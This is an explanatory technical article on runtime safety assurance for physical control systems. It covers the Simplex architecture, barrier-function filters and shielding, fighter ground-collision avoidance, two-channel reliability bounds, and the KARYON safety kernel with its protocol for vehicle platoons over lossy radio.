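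An aircraft in flight can rarely just stop. If a drone's safety kernel rejects a command that would tip the drone over, the motors still need a setting a few milliseconds later. The kernel can repeat the last accepted command for a moment, but a gust may soon make that command wrong. The kernel then has to replace the rejected command with one from a second controller that is simple enough to trust.

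## Handing control to a simpler controller

Systems that replace a dangerous command with one from a second, trusted controller usually follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions and may be too complex for anyone to prove safe. A simple controller that engineers can prove safe stands by. A decision module keeps checking whether the simple controller could still recover the machine, and hands it control before recovery becomes impossible. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, says this design keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the advanced one.

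### Testing for recovery instead of correctness

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items, so that it can only rearrange the list. A single pass through the output then shows whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

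Steering commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha therefore tests only whether the simple controller could still recover the machine after the command. If it couldn't, the decision module rejects the command. Otherwise the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. A drone built this way may fly badly or miss its destination, but it should not crash.

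Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and specific to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Trust in this simpler controller comes from long experience rather than a proof. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

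Engineers also have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, and that both always get processor time before their deadlines. As with Rushby's safety kernels, an underlying microkernel or separation kernel can provide both guarantees, but it cannot make the two components correct. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a bug in the decision module can remove the protection.

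### The last moment to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine in admissible states from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller can prevent a crash.

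The recoverable set depends on the simple controller and on the machine's physical limits. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second (m/s). Its simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes engage 0.1 seconds after the decision to switch.

1. During the delay, the car travels 20 × 0.1 = 2 m.
2. Braking to a stop takes v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.
3. The switch must therefore come at least 42 m before the obstacle.

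This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty advanced controller might accelerate instead. At 3 m/s², the car would be moving at 20.3 m/s when it started braking, and its total stopping distance would rise to 43.2 m. If the decision module also checks only every 0.1 seconds, the car could accelerate for 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage, which would raise the distance to 46.5 m. Switching conditions therefore commonly shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how often the module checks it.

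For a car on a straight road, a formula gives the whole recoverable set. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate part of the set in advance. One method uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the machine is from its target state and always falls while the simple controller is in charge. If every state below some value of the function is admissible, the simple controller keeps the machine within that region. The check during operation is then very quick, but the region may be much smaller than the true recoverable set.

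The alternative is to simulate the recovery while the machine is running. The decision module predicts where the simple controller would take the machine and checks that the path is admissible and ends somewhere safe. A ground vehicle could come to a standstill, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, could circle in clear air. Simulation can cover a larger set of states and adapts more easily to a changing environment, but it takes more processor time, and errors can grow as the prediction gets longer.

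### Switching, altering and shielding

Handing over control completely can be abrupt. A car that does nothing until 42 m and then brakes at full force is safe but unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change a command only as much as necessary, usually with a *control barrier function*, a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that keep h from falling too fast as it approaches zero, and chooses the one closest to the advanced controller's command.

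For the car, ignoring the delay, let h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Suppose the designer requires that h never fall faster than its own value per second, so dh/dt ≥ −h. If the car accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5), and the requirement becomes a ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

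| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter begins to restrict this car at 72 m, much earlier but more gently than a switch would. A car restricted this way would already have slowed before reaching 40 m. The designer can let h fall faster, which makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

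Researchers disagree about which method gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching can cause "chatter", in which control flips rapidly between the two controllers and wears out motors and valves. They recommend barrier filters partly because their output changes smoothly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object that small fluctuations near the boundary turn a barrier filter's constraints on and off. Both can be right, because the limit in the car example is a smooth function of distance and speed, while a real filter receives noisy measurements and acts at intervals.

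Barrier filters are also harder to run within a fixed time limit. In the car example, finding the closest permitted command takes one line of arithmetic, but in general the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some machines the solving time is hard to bound. The problem may also have no solution, for example when the brakes are too weak to satisfy the constraint.

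*Shielding* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy for choosing actions by trial and error. Before each action, the shield checks whether the machine could still stay safe after taking it, and replaces the action if not. The program can then make mistakes during training without crashing a real drone. However, a policy trained only with a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself, so removing the shield after training may be unsafe.

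### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for switching comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. Its "advanced controller" is the human pilot. The simple controller performs one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path of this manoeuvre, compares it with a digital terrain map, and takes over when the path would come too close to the ground.

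Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

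The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which an F-16 under control flies into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 fatalities. The rescues are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they cannot confirm the 98% estimate, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

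According to Air Combat Command, the tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and representative, an engineer could be 95% confident that the system fails less than about once in 560 activations. That limit is far above one in a billion, but the two figures measure different things. A backup that acts only in rare emergencies can save many lives even if it occasionally fails.

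The designers worried at least as much about unnecessary activations. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured each recovery by the time left before it would be too late, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

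The F-35 received the system in 2019, and *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

ASTM F3269 is a civil aviation standard for this general approach. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It describes how a trusted monitor can limit the behaviour of a complex function by switching to a recovery function when necessary. A manufacturer that follows the standard must still convince the regulator that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function can be trusted.

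### The reliability of two unequal channels

As Butler and Finelli showed, engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two separately written programs, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. One channel must be so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning it will never fail, however long it operates.

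The work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is much simpler and hard-wired. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails when a randomly chosen emergency demands a shutdown. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

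1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both channels fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of a failed shutdown is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every emergency. Knowing it therefore says nothing about whether A will fail in this one. The two events are independent, and the probability of a failed shutdown is at most p_A × p_B.

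The third step does not work for two ordinary channels. If B has just failed, the emergency is probably difficult, so A is more likely to fail too.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the company behind both channels is equally likely to be careful, with both probabilities at 10⁻⁴, or careless, with both at 10⁻². The correct average of the product p_A × p_B is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two separate averages, each 0.00505, gives about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is only about half the correct value.

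Littlewood and Rushby handle such links with a third number, C, the probability of a mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They assume that such a mistake always causes failure. If C accounts for every link between the assessor's beliefs, then:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is no shared mistake. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻³ plausible for each and 10⁻⁵ plausible for C. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Most of this comes from C, so improving both channels tenfold would reduce the total only to about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for claims about shared failures, which effectively rules out using this method to claim one in a billion.

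An Airbus A340 flight to London in 2005 is an example of a shared mistake. Two of the plane's engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one the system had rated healthier could not send its commands. A backup should have warned the crew about the low fuel, but the display showed its warnings only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what safety requires, such as enough fuel in the tanks that feed the engines, and not the detailed specification of the main software.

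### The price of false alarms

A reactor's protection system can also shut the reactor down unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such false alarms, and to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor watches a channel that operates continuously. They bound two rates:

- missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁
- false alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + F_B × P₂

F_A is the failure rate of the main channel. P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure, and P₂ is the probability that it has a fault that could cause false alarms. F_B is the rate of false alarms if the monitor has the second kind of fault. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the two channels share, such as sensors.

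Suppose the main channel fails once in 100,000 hours and P₁ is 10⁻³. Ignoring failures in shared parts, the monitor misses a main-channel failure at most once in 100 million hours. If P₂ and F_B are both 10⁻³, with F_B measured per hour, false alarms occur at most once in a million hours, a bound 100 times higher than the one for missed failures. That rate is acceptable if a false alarm only turns on a warning light, but if it triggers a takeover of an aircraft's controls at a bad moment, the monitor may be more dangerous than the fault it guards against.

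This nearly happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received genuine readings of roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates impossible, so the monitor, working as specified, treated the readings as a sign that the data connection had failed and triggered a reset.

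In a Simplex system, the probability of imperfection has to cover the switch and the simple controller as well as the monitor, because a fault in any of them can prevent recovery. The advanced controller's quality still matters, because if it fails a thousand times as often, the formula's bound on missed failures rises almost a thousandfold, unless shared parts account for most of that bound.

### Learned controllers

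The safety argument for Simplex does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can use Simplex with neural networks they cannot verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also drops the requirement to prove the backup controller safe in advance, and instead checks the backup's proposed commands during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

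Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex system on a real wheeled robot in October 2026. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as a parcel delivery robot on a pavement might. They used two versions of a simple path-following controller as backups. One drove at 1 m/s and had the larger recoverable set, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and generally returned to the path faster. Every 0.05 seconds, the decision module predicted where the current command would lead and checked whether a backup could recover from there.

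The researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering to imitate a serious fault. The table shows how the robot's largest distance from the path varied with how far ahead the module predicted. The last two columns are for circular tracks.

| Prediction | Idealised simulation | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
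| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The shortest prediction kept the robot safe in all 4,000 idealised runs, which used the same equations as the safety analysis, but it allowed the largest errors on the real robot. The equations left out wheel slip and the motors' delays, so the robot could reach states from which the backup could not recover in time. Only the 0.75-second prediction kept every tested configuration within the limit. The researchers found that margin by experiment, so the guarantee for the real robot depends partly on testing.

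In a later experiment, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver replaced the faulty controller. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a backup can protect a learned controller without constantly interrupting it. Over more than 80,000 decisions, the checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, although this observed maximum is not a proven worst-case execution time.

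### Where the protection can fail

If the recoverable set is too small, the backup takes over needlessly. In Jäger and colleagues' idealised simulations, the slower backup took over at an average of 0.41 m from the path, although the robot was allowed 1 m. This is partly because a backup can recover from different positions on left-hand and right-hand bends, so a set that is safe for every bend is small. The researchers therefore calculated separate sets in advance and combined only those that the path ahead required. Using both backups raised the average only to 0.44 m. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods for designing backup controllers because these neither try to maximise the safe region nor set a deadline for recovery.

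If the decision module returns control as soon as the machine crosses back inside the boundary, a faulty advanced controller can push it straight out again, and the two controllers may alternate many times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the machine to be both safe and stable before the advanced controller takes over again. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft will clear the terrain. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot enters a smaller inner region around its path.

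Switching between backup controllers adds another risk. With a 0.5-second prediction, each of the robot's two backups kept it within the 1 m limit when used alone. When the system could switch between them during a recovery, the robot crossed the limit three times. The second backup was meant to speed up recovery, but on the real robot the switch sometimes happened at the wrong moment.

Bad sensing undermines every version of the method, because the decision module relies on the state it measures. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance by 5 m, the module switches at 37 m instead of 42 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half the expected deceleration, the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s even when the module switches at 42 m. Designers can add a margin for each such error, but every margin makes unnecessary interventions more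 likely.

Auto GCAS does nothing if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This design puts "do no harm" first, which is reasonable when an alert pilot is usually there to fly the aircraft. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so it needs a mode that is safe even with poor information, and a way to switch modes when its data gets worse.

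## Safety kernels for vehicles that cooperate over unreliable radio

Cars that share data by radio can drive closer together than cars that use only their own sensors, but the radio can lose any message at any time. A driverless car that depends on these messages needs a fallback way to drive without them, and a trusted component that switches to it before missing data causes a crash. The EU project KARYON ("Kernel-based Architecture for safetY-critical cONtrol") developed a safety kernel for this purpose from October 2011 to December 2014. António Casimiro of the University of Lisbon coordinated the project.

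Radio lets a whole line of cars react at once. Without it, if each car takes time T to react to the car in front, the last of n cars starts braking (n − 1) × T after the leader. With six cars and half a second each, that is 2.5 seconds. As Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2018) explain in *How to Stop Disagreeing and Start Cooperating*, cars that announce their braking by radio can all start after a single exchange of messages. Even without radio, if all the cars brake equally hard, each needs a headway (the gap to the car in front, expressed as time) of only T, because the car in front of it also brakes late. The paper therefore overstates the difference when it concludes that the last car's headway has to grow with the length of the line. Radio can still shorten the headway by cutting the delay and by letting each car know how hard the others can brake.

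In return, safety comes to depend on the network, as Casimiro pointed out in *Safe, affordable technology opens the way to automated transport*, an interview published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The safety of a control function that expects radio messages is limited by how reliably the network delivers them on time and intact.

### The hybridization line

KARYON's engineers tried to make radio communication more predictable but did not let safety depend on it. They divided each car's computing into a part whose timing they could prove at design time and a part whose timing they could not, and called the boundary the hybridization line. The idea dates from the early 2000s, and Veríssimo explains it in his 2006 article *Travelling through Wormholes*.

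Theories of distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages, usually make the same timing assumptions for every part of the system. A synchronous model sets a known time limit for every message and computation, while an asynchronous model sets none. Neither model suits cars that cooperate by radio, because radio messages would sometimes exceed any time limit, and without time limits no algorithm can guarantee braking before a collision. Other researchers had relied on periods in which the entire system happened to run on time. Veríssimo observed that timing also varies from one part of a system to another, so designers can build a small part that always runs on time and leave the rest as it is.

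Veríssimo named the small part the "wormhole" and the rest the "payload". Payload programs can use the wormhole only through gateways with fixed interfaces. One prototype, the Timely Computing Base, offered three services: running a function by a deadline, measuring how long something took, and detecting missed deadlines. With such a service, a car's trajectory planner could schedule the wormhole to start slowing the car in 100 milliseconds unless the planner cancels the request, so the car would slow down on time even if the planner hung.

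KARYON's kernels have no guaranteed connection to one another, although wormholes in different machines can have one. Each car has a separate kernel, and the radio is above the line, along with video processing and other components whose timing is uncertain. A kernel can therefore guarantee that its own car responds in time when messages are missing, but not that any other car receives a message.

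Engineers give each function several levels of service. For example, a car could detect obstacles with a camera and software that identifies them, or at a lower level with just a distance sensor. The lowest level must always be available, so it can only use components below the line, whose timing is proven.

Casimiro argued in the interview that this division saves money, because components above the line do not need certification to ASIL D, the strictest grade for car safety. The kernel can exclude them when they malfunction. The saving shrinks as the lowest level needs more components, since its sensors, brakes and software must still meet that standard.

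KARYON's kernel checks whether driving conditions still match those that engineers assumed when they proved a way of driving safe. The kernels for traffic lights and reactors inspect individual commands instead. Like Simplex, KARYON's kernel falls back to a simpler mode, but it does so when data are late or doubtful, not in response to a prediction of where the car will go. It would therefore not catch wrong commands that a planner sent on time and based on good data.

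### One cycle of the kernel

Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino (2017), in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, describe the kernel's design in detail. When the car starts, the kernel reads a configuration file with the safety rules. Each rule states what must be true for a function to run at a particular level. In one example, a car may keep a shorter distance from the object in front only if the validity of its sensor data, a number that expresses how far the data can be trusted, is above 70. The kernel then repeats the following cycle:

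1. Components send the kernel their data, the validity of those data, and "heartbeats", short messages that show a program is still running. The kernel also receives the level of service that the cars have agreed on. A small program called the listener stores each item as it arrives.
2. The timing-failure detector checks whether each expected input arrived before its deadline, and marks those that did not.
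3. The safety manager compares the stored values with the rules. For each function, it chooses the highest level whose rules all hold.
4. The kernel sends the components their new settings. If several components supply the same quantity, such as the distance to the car in front, a switch forwards the value from the one that suits the chosen level.

An input that alternates between late and on time could make the car change levels constantly. The detector therefore declares an input late only after a set number of failures in a row, and timely again only after a set number of successes. Waiting for repeated failures delays the kernel's response. If a heartbeat is due every 100 ms and the detector acts on the third failure, a car at 30 metres per second (m/s) travels about 9 m before the kernel responds.

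The validity values are a weak point because the kernel cannot check them itself. If fog blinds a camera but its software still reports a validity of 90, the rules are still satisfied and the car stays at the higher level. KARYON's researchers recognised this problem, and *The KARYON Project* (Casimiro, Kaiser and colleagues, 2013) describes work on a model of sensor faults that would let engineers write rules in terms of the quality of perception. The model's usefulness depends on how well it covers the ways real sensors fail.

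### A platoon with two levels of service

A line of cars that drive close together under automatic control is called a platoon. Suppose a platoon travels at 30 m/s, and each car needs 0.5 seconds to detect that the car in front is braking and apply its own brakes. The weakest car can brake at 5 m/s² and the strongest at 8 m/s². Engineers could define two levels:

| | Cooperative | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
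| Gap to the car in front | 16 m | 50 m |
| Hardest braking allowed | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Position data | Validity above 70 | Not needed |
| Heartbeat from the cooperative planner | On time | Not needed |
| Radio data from every car | Complete in the last exchange | Not needed |
| Level agreed by the platoon | Cooperative | Any |

The braking limits explain the gaps. At the autonomous level, a strong car may stop in 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 m. A weak car behind it travels 105 m, 15 m before its brakes engage and 90 m while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 49 m. At the cooperative level, no car brakes harder than the weakest one can. All the cars then take the same distance to stop once they start braking, so the gap only has to cover the 15 m a car travels before its brakes engage.

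If the radio fails, the kernel selects the autonomous level within one cycle, but the second car is still only 16 m behind the first and must widen the gap by 34 m. If it slows at 1 m/s² for 5.8 seconds and then accelerates at the same rate, it regains its original speed after 11.7 seconds with the gap it needs. The third car has to fall back twice as far, because the second car has also moved back. At the same rates, this takes 16.5 seconds, and the gap in front of the third car doesn't start to grow until the second car begins to accelerate.

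Throughout that time, the cars are in autonomous mode but too close together for it to be safe. If a car with strong brakes slowed at 8 m/s² early in the transition, a car with weaker brakes behind it would hit it. Each car must therefore limit its braking to 5 m/s² until the gap behind it has opened, which a rear sensor or a timer can confirm.

This protects the cars behind but increases the risk to whatever is in front. A leader limited to braking at 5 m/s² needs 90 m to stop instead of 56 m, so it has to detect a pedestrian much earlier.

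Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014), in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures*, propose levels of the same kind, with longer headways and wider acceleration limits as the level falls. They call the change from the highest level to the lowest "a critical time". Their analysis assumes that engineers have proved each level safe, but such proofs do not automatically cover the seconds during which vehicles change levels.

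### Agreeing on a level

Each kernel sets the level for its own car, but all the cars in a platoon need to be at the same level. If the leader has gone back to autonomous braking while the second car still follows at 16 m, the cars may collide even though both kernels have worked as specified.

In the 2014 paper, every car reports the highest level it can safely support, and all the cars use the lowest level reported. In its example with three levels, a car reports "high" if the errors in its position and speed are both within fixed limits, "medium" if only the speed error is, and "low" if neither is. If four cars report high, high, medium and high, they all use medium.

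The rule works if every vehicle has the same list of reports, but no protocol can ensure that over a radio that loses messages. Suppose two cars follow a fixed protocol and choose the cooperative level whenever all messages arrive. If only the last message is lost, its sender cannot tell and still chooses the cooperative level, so the receiver must choose it too for the two to agree. The same reasoning then applies to the message before that, and so on back to the first. The cars would therefore have to cooperate even when no messages arrive, a case in which they must not cooperate.

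Letting the cars make random choices reduces the risk of disagreement only a little. Morales-Ponce and colleagues cite a theorem from Nancy Lynch's textbook *Distributed Algorithms* that any protocol with r rounds of messages has a probability of disagreement of at least 1/(r + 1) under the worst pattern of message losses, though not under typical ones. The probability of cooperating has to be 1 when every message arrives and 0 when none does, and each round can account for only part of that difference. After ten rounds, the worst-case risk of disagreement is still at least 9%. If each round took 110 ms, the cars would have travelled 33 m by then.

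### Ending a disagreement within one round

Since the cars cannot always agree, Morales-Ponce and colleagues designed a protocol that limits how long each disagreement lasts. All the cars divide time into the same rounds. A round must be at least as long as the longest message delay plus twice the largest difference between two cars' clocks. With a delay of 100 ms and clocks within 5 ms of each other, that is 110 ms. The protocol works as follows:

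1. During a round, each car repeatedly broadcasts its own report and passes on the reports it has received, so a car can get a missing report from a third one.
2. At the end of the round, each car checks whether it has a report from every member of the platoon.
3. If it has them all, it uses the lowest reported level during the next round.
4. If any report is missing, it uses the autonomous level during the next round, and also reports "autonomous" to the others.

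Suppose that in round 1, car B receives no copy of car C's report, and that every other message arrives.

| Round | Cars A, C and D | Car B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperative | Cooperative | B misses C's report |
| 2 | Cooperative | Autonomous | B reports "autonomous" |
| 3 | Autonomous | Autonomous | All reports arrive |
| 4 | Cooperative | Cooperative | Normal driving resumes |

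The cars disagree only in round 2, and the protocol would end the disagreement even if the radio failed completely in that round. A car that receives B's report has to use the autonomous level because it is the lowest level, and a car that doesn't receive the report has to do the same because a report is missing.

At 30 m/s, a car travels 3.3 m in a round of 110 ms. A round this short leaves little time to repeat lost messages, and the researchers recommend at least 260 ms, in which the car travels 7.8 m. In an emergency, a car that starts braking one round late stops 7.8 m further on. All the cars have fallen back two rounds after the start of the round with the lost message, which is 520 ms or 15.6 m of travel. The 2018 paper recommends a headway of at least 520 ms.

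The bound applies to each disagreement separately and does not limit how many there are. Under the 2014 rules, all the cars stay autonomous as long as every round contains a loss, but if losses occur in every second round, the cars disagree in every second round. The 2018 version is more exposed to repeated disagreements because a car returns to the cooperative level as soon as it receives matching reports from all the others, even if every report says "autonomous". Losses in every round can then also cause a disagreement in every second round. The paper's guarantee is therefore agreement in at least one of any two consecutive rounds.

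Morales-Ponce and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three cars. The second car stops receiving messages from the third and assumes that it is now the last in the platoon. It then loses contact with the leader too, just as the leader brakes for a pedestrian. The second car switches to autonomous braking, while the third, unaware of any problem, follows at the short distance. With the protocol, all three cars would have switched to autonomous mode at the first loss of messages and begun to spread out.

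The benefit depends on the time between the two events. If that time is less than two rounds, the protocol makes no difference, according to the paper. Even after two seconds of slowing at 1 m/s², a gap has grown by only 2 m. In the first few seconds, the shared braking limit provides most of the cars' protection.

### Simulations, processors and model cars

The researchers tested the protocol in the ns-3 network simulator with two to eight vehicles that used IEEE 802.11p, a version of Wi-Fi for cars. Each vehicle repeated its messages every 50 ms, and the simulated radio lost 14% to 17% of packets. Each run lasted six minutes.

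| Vehicles | Share of rounds in cooperative mode, with rounds of 260 ms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 or more | About 98% |

Larger platoons did better because more cars could relay a report that another car had missed. In a separate run with frequent message losses, four vehicles using 160 ms rounds never disagreed for more than one round at a time. The proof already establishes this bound under the same assumptions, so the result is more a check on the program than new evidence.

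The figure for two vehicles is surprisingly low. A vehicle can send its report four times in a 260 ms round. If the radio lost each copy independently with 16% probability, all four would fail in fewer than one round in a thousand, and the pair would cooperate more than 99% of the time. The losses in the simulation were therefore probably not independent. They may have come in bursts, as they do on real roads when a truck blocks the signal, and a burst can block every copy sent in a round.

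The simulations counted the rounds spent in each mode but did not model the gaps between vehicles. A six-minute run has about 1,385 rounds, so 98% cooperation leaves about 28 rounds without it. Since each interruption affects at least two rounds, there could have been up to 14 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. With two vehicles, there could have been one every three seconds. At the rate in the platoon example, the gap widens by about 3 cm during a 260 ms autonomous round, so the cars would remain close together through most of these interruptions. The short gap therefore has to be safe without radio for as long as it takes to widen.

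The kernel's speed also matters, because a late input can go unnoticed for up to one kernel period. Casimiro and colleagues measured two versions in 2017. The first ran on a LEON3, a processor design common in European spacecraft, implemented on a reprogrammable chip, and took about 6 ms to check 100 rules. The second ran on a 700 MHz Raspberry Pi and took at most 0.3 ms. The time grew in proportion to the number of rules, so the LEON3 version would need about 60 ms to check 1,000 rules, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 1.8 m.

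The design requires worst-case execution times, but these figures are averages of 100 runs with very simple rules, each with a single comparison. The period must be at least N × C₁ + C₂, where N is the largest number of inputs in a period, C₁ is the longest time for storing one input, and C₂ is the longest time for the rest of the cycle. The researchers measured only the time for the rest of the cycle, not the time for storing inputs. The faster version also ran on a real-time variant of Linux, and nobody has proved the kind of bounds for Linux that components below the hybridization line are supposed to have.

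*Safety Kernel for Cooperative Sensor-Based Systems* (Costa, 2013) describes an earlier prototype built on AIR, a partitioned system for spacecraft that follows ARINC 653. AIR suits the architecture better because its partitions protect the kernel from the uncertain components. Costa's examples were automatic steering and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The test runs included poor satellite positioning and a late input.

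Casimiro's 2017 paper also proposes a hardware observer for the kernel. It sits on the connection between the processor and memory, where it counts incoming packets and times each cycle without slowing the software. If the kernel receives too many packets or misses its deadline, the observer raises an alarm. Casimiro and colleagues say that no corrective action is guaranteed to work at that point, because the design does not account for the situation. A ground vehicle or a ship may still be able to stop safely.

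The complete architecture ran on Gulliver, a set of model vehicles with sensors and radios. *Vehicular Coordination via a Safety Kernel in the Gulliver Test-bed* (Casimiro, Morales-Ponce and colleagues, 2014) describes four parts working together: a map of nearby objects, the safety kernel, the agreement protocol, and a driving program that follows the agreed level. In demonstrations, the vehicles changed lanes and crossed intersections. This shows that engineers can connect the parts, but gives little evidence about full-size cars, which are heavier, faster and farther apart.

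### What the guarantee takes for granted

The one-round bound holds only if every car has the same list of members. If a car leaves the motorway without notice, it stops sending reports and the others stay autonomous until the list changes, which is inconvenient but safe. Differing lists are more dangerous. If car C is on its own list but not on car A's, A may continue to cooperate without receiving anything from C, and the disagreement can last much longer than a round.

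Morales-Ponce and colleagues assume that a separate membership service maintains the list. As the 2018 paper notes, such services sometimes have to reach exact agreement themselves, for example when the member that leads the group fails. Part of the impossible problem has therefore moved into the membership service. Membership changes are rarer than changes of level, and the service could be designed to leave cooperative mode whenever membership is uncertain, but the proof does not cover this. It also does not cover a human driver without a radio who pulls into the gap, which only the car's own sensors can detect.

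The cars also need synchronised clocks, which satellite navigation can provide. In a tunnel they have to rely on their own clocks. If two clocks drift apart by 40 microseconds every second, they differ by more than 5 ms after about two minutes, and messages may then fall into the wrong round. To avoid this, a car could return to autonomous mode when it has been without a satellite signal for too long.

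Messages that take longer than the assumed 100 ms do not break the one-round bound. Each message in the protocol carries its round number, so a car ignores a late one and falls back as if it had never arrived. Le Lann (2017), in *Safe Automated Driving on Highways*, cites research on 802.11p in which cars waited 75 to 212 ms on average just to access the radio channel, with no upper limit. Heavy traffic could therefore leave the cars with few chances to cooperate, even though the bound holds.

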